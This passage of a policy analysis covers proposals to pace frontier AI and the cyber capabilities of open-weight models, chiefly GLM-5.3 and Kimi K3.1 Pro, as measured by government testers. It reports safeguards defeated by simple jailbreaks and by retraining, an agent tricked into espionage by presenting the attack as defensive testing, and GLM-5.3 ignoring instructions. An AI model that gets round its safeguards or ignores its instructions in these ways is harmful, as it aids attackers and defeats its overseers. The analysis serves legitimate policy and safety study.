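If every leading company paused together, none would lose its position. But an agreement among competitors to hold back their products can violate antitrust law, which exists partly to stop companies from restricting supply. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in September, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to such an agreement.

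A lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage detailed talks about timing, even though it is only an allegation and executives can support the same policy without having agreed on anything. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one. Each company can still slow down on its own, as Anthropic did in November, or follow a law that applies to them all.

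### The law Amodei wants

Amodei's second essay proposes a federal law with five parts:

- **Risk assessment:** companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing:** government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models.
- **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier company would have to give them roughly the access of an employee.
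- **A speed limit:** companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
- **Pacing:** the government could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The government could block internal training and use as well as commercial releases, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Amodei's earlier proposal would have let it block only releases.

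Amodei prefers to pace AI development by blocking unsafe models, because this rewards companies for making their models safer. Lifland prefers to limit computing power for research, because blocking models would require officials to make contested judgments about whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and he doubts that the science of risk assessment can settle them. He would still give the government the power to block models, since the alternative is to trust each company to weigh the public's interests against its own.

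Amodei also wants the federal law to mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the law. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both points. He is less convinced by Amodei's argument that Anthropic can pull the industry towards better practices by competing at the frontier, because competing there also encourages rivals to build more powerful models sooner.

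Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to signal to China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so a law that binds only American companies could not provide enough time.

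## Open-weight models, releases that cannot be withdrawn

Restricting a model keeps its abilities from attackers only until somebody publishes the weights of a comparable one. In 2026, the strongest open-weight models came from the Chinese companies Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi. By November, anyone could download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which breaks into simulated company networks about as often as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted users.

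### How many months behind

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July paper from the UK's AISI, estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones at hacking by 4 to 7 months. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. AISI calculates the gap by finding the closed model whose test results are most similar to an open model's and counting the months between their releases.

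In the institute's tests, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on 70 short tasks. These ranged from work for a technically minded novice to work that usually takes ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the 32-step network attack that Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to finish. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it used few networks and can't tell whether the model stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The institute also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the real gap may be slightly smaller.

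CAISI, the US testing centre, came to a similar view. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, but with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability. GLM-5.2 was therefore about four months behind at hacking and six months behind overall.

The gap was much wider for building exploits. When the two agencies tested Kimi K3 together in July, it never gained full control of its target in the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, while the leading US models did so in 20 on average. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports that K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts. The agencies had turned off the US models' safeguards, so the results show what those models can do, which is more than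 an ordinary customer would get from them.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness. If developers train open models partly on closed models' answers, and filters block most answers about exploits, the open models have fewer such answers to learn from. Filters on closed models might therefore slow the progress of open models too, though nobody has tested this.

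Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was Irregular's best result for an open model, but behind the leading closed ones.

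In December, the UK institute tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new networks with stronger defences. On the first, a small company network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Neither broke into Zero Energy, the hardest network, though GPT-6 Astra had. Ten attempts are too few to show whether Kimi or Mythos 5 is better. The networks also had no human defenders, and the institute cautions that success doesn't necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network.

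The table gives the closest matches, with delays counted from the closed model's release to the open model's weights.

| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Kind of test | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Long network attack | Just under 7 months |
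| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Building exploits | Nearly 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Attacks on better-defended networks | About 5 months |

In July, AISI warned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap between open and closed models has "broadly held", which means open models did repeat the jump, after about the usual delay. If that delay holds, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical, would appear between January and April 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

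### Which safeguards survive

A developer's classifiers, monitoring, identity checks and bans work only on requests that pass through its servers, and someone running downloaded weights doesn't use those servers. Other companies that host the model can add their own filters, but an attacker can pick a different host.

Refusal training is part of the model, so it is released with the weights, but it offers little protection. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. Often an attacker wouldn't need to retrain the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the UK institute's tests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of attempts with simple techniques that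 failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the UK institute's experience with other open models has been similar.

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. This safeguard should last longer, because a user would have to teach the model the missing skills instead of unlocking them. But it also makes the model less useful to defenders, and a model that is good at programming may learn many of those skills anyway.

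A developer that publishes a model's weights also gives up the records it could use to detect misuse. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Closed models are misused too, and here the group tricked the agent by presenting the attack as defensive testing. But Anthropic could notice the campaign because it ran the service. If the group had used downloaded weights, the victims would have had to discover the attack themselves.

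Whoever runs an open-weight model also has to deal with its misaligned actions. Moonshot warned in its release notes for Kimi K3 that the model might make unexpected decisions when a request is ambiguous, and advised users to set explicit limits. GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in some of Irregular's tests. OpenAI can pause a customer's agent when its monitors detect a dangerous action, but Z.ai cannot do that for a copy of GLM-5.3 on someone else's machine.

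### How Z.ai and Moonshot changed their releases

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August, it said it would withhold the weights for two weeks and give selected security partners access first because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks and described three safeguards: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks.

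A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The researcher saw it as a sign that China's management of these risks was becoming more sophisticated. Concordia AI is not fully independent, since it published a framework for open-weight risks with Z.ai in November.

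The two-week delay was a real but small change. Two of the three safeguards depend on hosting, so they don't apply to downloaded copies. Two weeks would be enough to find serious problems with the model, but not to repair much software, because after five months open-source maintainers still hadn't patched most of the flaws Anthropic had reported. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

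Moonshot released Kimi K3 before its weights. On 23 July, four days before the promised weights release, the British and American agencies published an assessment reporting that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot went ahead with the release under a custom licence.

In October, Moonshot announced that it had deliberately weakened the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and practice tasks while keeping general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of measuring and reducing the model's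 ability to write exploits unusually frank for a product launch, but notes that nobody outside the company could check the figures at the time.

The UK institute's December results suggest that K3.1 Pro kept a lot of ability despite the cuts. Moonshot built it by training K3 further, and K3 could already occasionally finish a simulated network attack. The cuts may still have worked as intended, because breaking into a weakly defended network takes many skills besides writing new exploits, and nobody has tested a version of K3.1 Pro without the cuts.

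Those results came out more than a month after Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, too late to affect the decision. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute tested the hosted version, which customers had been able to use since 24 October. Moonshot could therefore have waited for such a test before publishing the weights.

### The marginal-risk argument

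Supporters of open release say a developer should judge a model by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could already do with existing tools. They argue that if attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects nobody and leaves defenders with one fewer model to use. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) made a related point about closed models, that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos.

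The argument is sound for any single release, but its conclusion depends on which existing tools the new model is compared with. Moonshot's rule compares it with the most capable models, including closed ones. K3.1 Pro satisfied that rule because GPT-6 Astra was clearly better at hacking. But an ordinary criminal can't use Astra or Mythos 5 without their safeguards. K3.1 Pro did offer such a person more than they could already download, since the UK institute describes it as the first open-weight model to reach this level.

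Even with the right comparison, small steps can add up to a large one. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 had scored 24%, so Moonshot could reasonably have called the difference modest. Z.ai could then justify its next release by pointing to K3, and Moonshot could justify the one after that by pointing to GLM-5.3. No company has to take responsibility for the total increase in capability, and the baseline never falls because nobody can withdraw published weights. Closed developers also benefit from the rising baseline. In June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by showing that weaker models, including an earlier Kimi model, could produce what the reported jailbreak had unlocked.

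Developers could address this by comparing each release with the tools available on a fixed date, such as a year earlier, so that small steps are counted together. But a company that withheld a model for this reason would still achieve little if its rivals kept releasing theirs. Anthropic cited this problem when it gave up its promise to pause alone.

There is little evidence of actual harm. In an essay summarised by Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed in early October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in more than a month of open availability. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but attackers rarely disclose which model they used, and with downloaded weights no provider has records that could show it. A month is also a short time for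 an attack to happen, be discovered and be traced.

### Why people want models nobody can take back

With an open-weight model, an organisation can keep its data in-house, as Hugging Face's investigators did in July, and adapt the model to a particular job. The provider can't change or retire the model. AISI adds that some safety research, including part of its own, requires access to the weights. Moonshot argues that open models also help organisations secure older systems that get little attention.

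Open models are often much cheaper too. In the UK institute's July tests, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, though DeepSeek's run went considerably worse. Low prices help attackers as well as, for example, a hospital that wants to scan its software every week. Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful break-ins cost about $42 each.

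Z.ai objected more broadly to the way Anthropic restricts Mythos. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, instead of leaving control to a few closed-model companies. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute similarly thinks the clearest argument for openness is that it prevents a concentration of power. This argument has become stronger since the US order in June showed how quickly allied countries can lose access to closed models. A country that already has the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro can't lose them that way, so its defenders can depend on the model, though the same permanence makes a dangerous release so worrying.

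Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Moonshot had so little computing capacity that it stopped taking new subscriptions three days after launching Kimi K3. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights lets the model spread on other companies' hardware.

These benefits justify publishing most models, but a developer doesn't have to publish the strongest one within two weeks of finishing it to provide them. It could give defenders the hosted version first, as Z.ai did, and hold the weights for several months while outside testers examine the model and maintainers fix the flaws it finds. Defenders would still get most of what they want from an open model, only later. The delay would mainly hurt those who can't use a hosted service and the developer, whose rivals may publish first.

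The Chinese government may decide how long its companies wait. In July, Xi Jinping called for openness in AI, and for security and control. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not yet settled the balance between them. In October, the government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, they could stop Z.ai or Moonshot from releasing successors to their current models. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that countries relying on open models as a fallback are more exposed to such political decisions than they usually assume. These countries could keep the weights they already have, but those would fall further behind with each new closed model.
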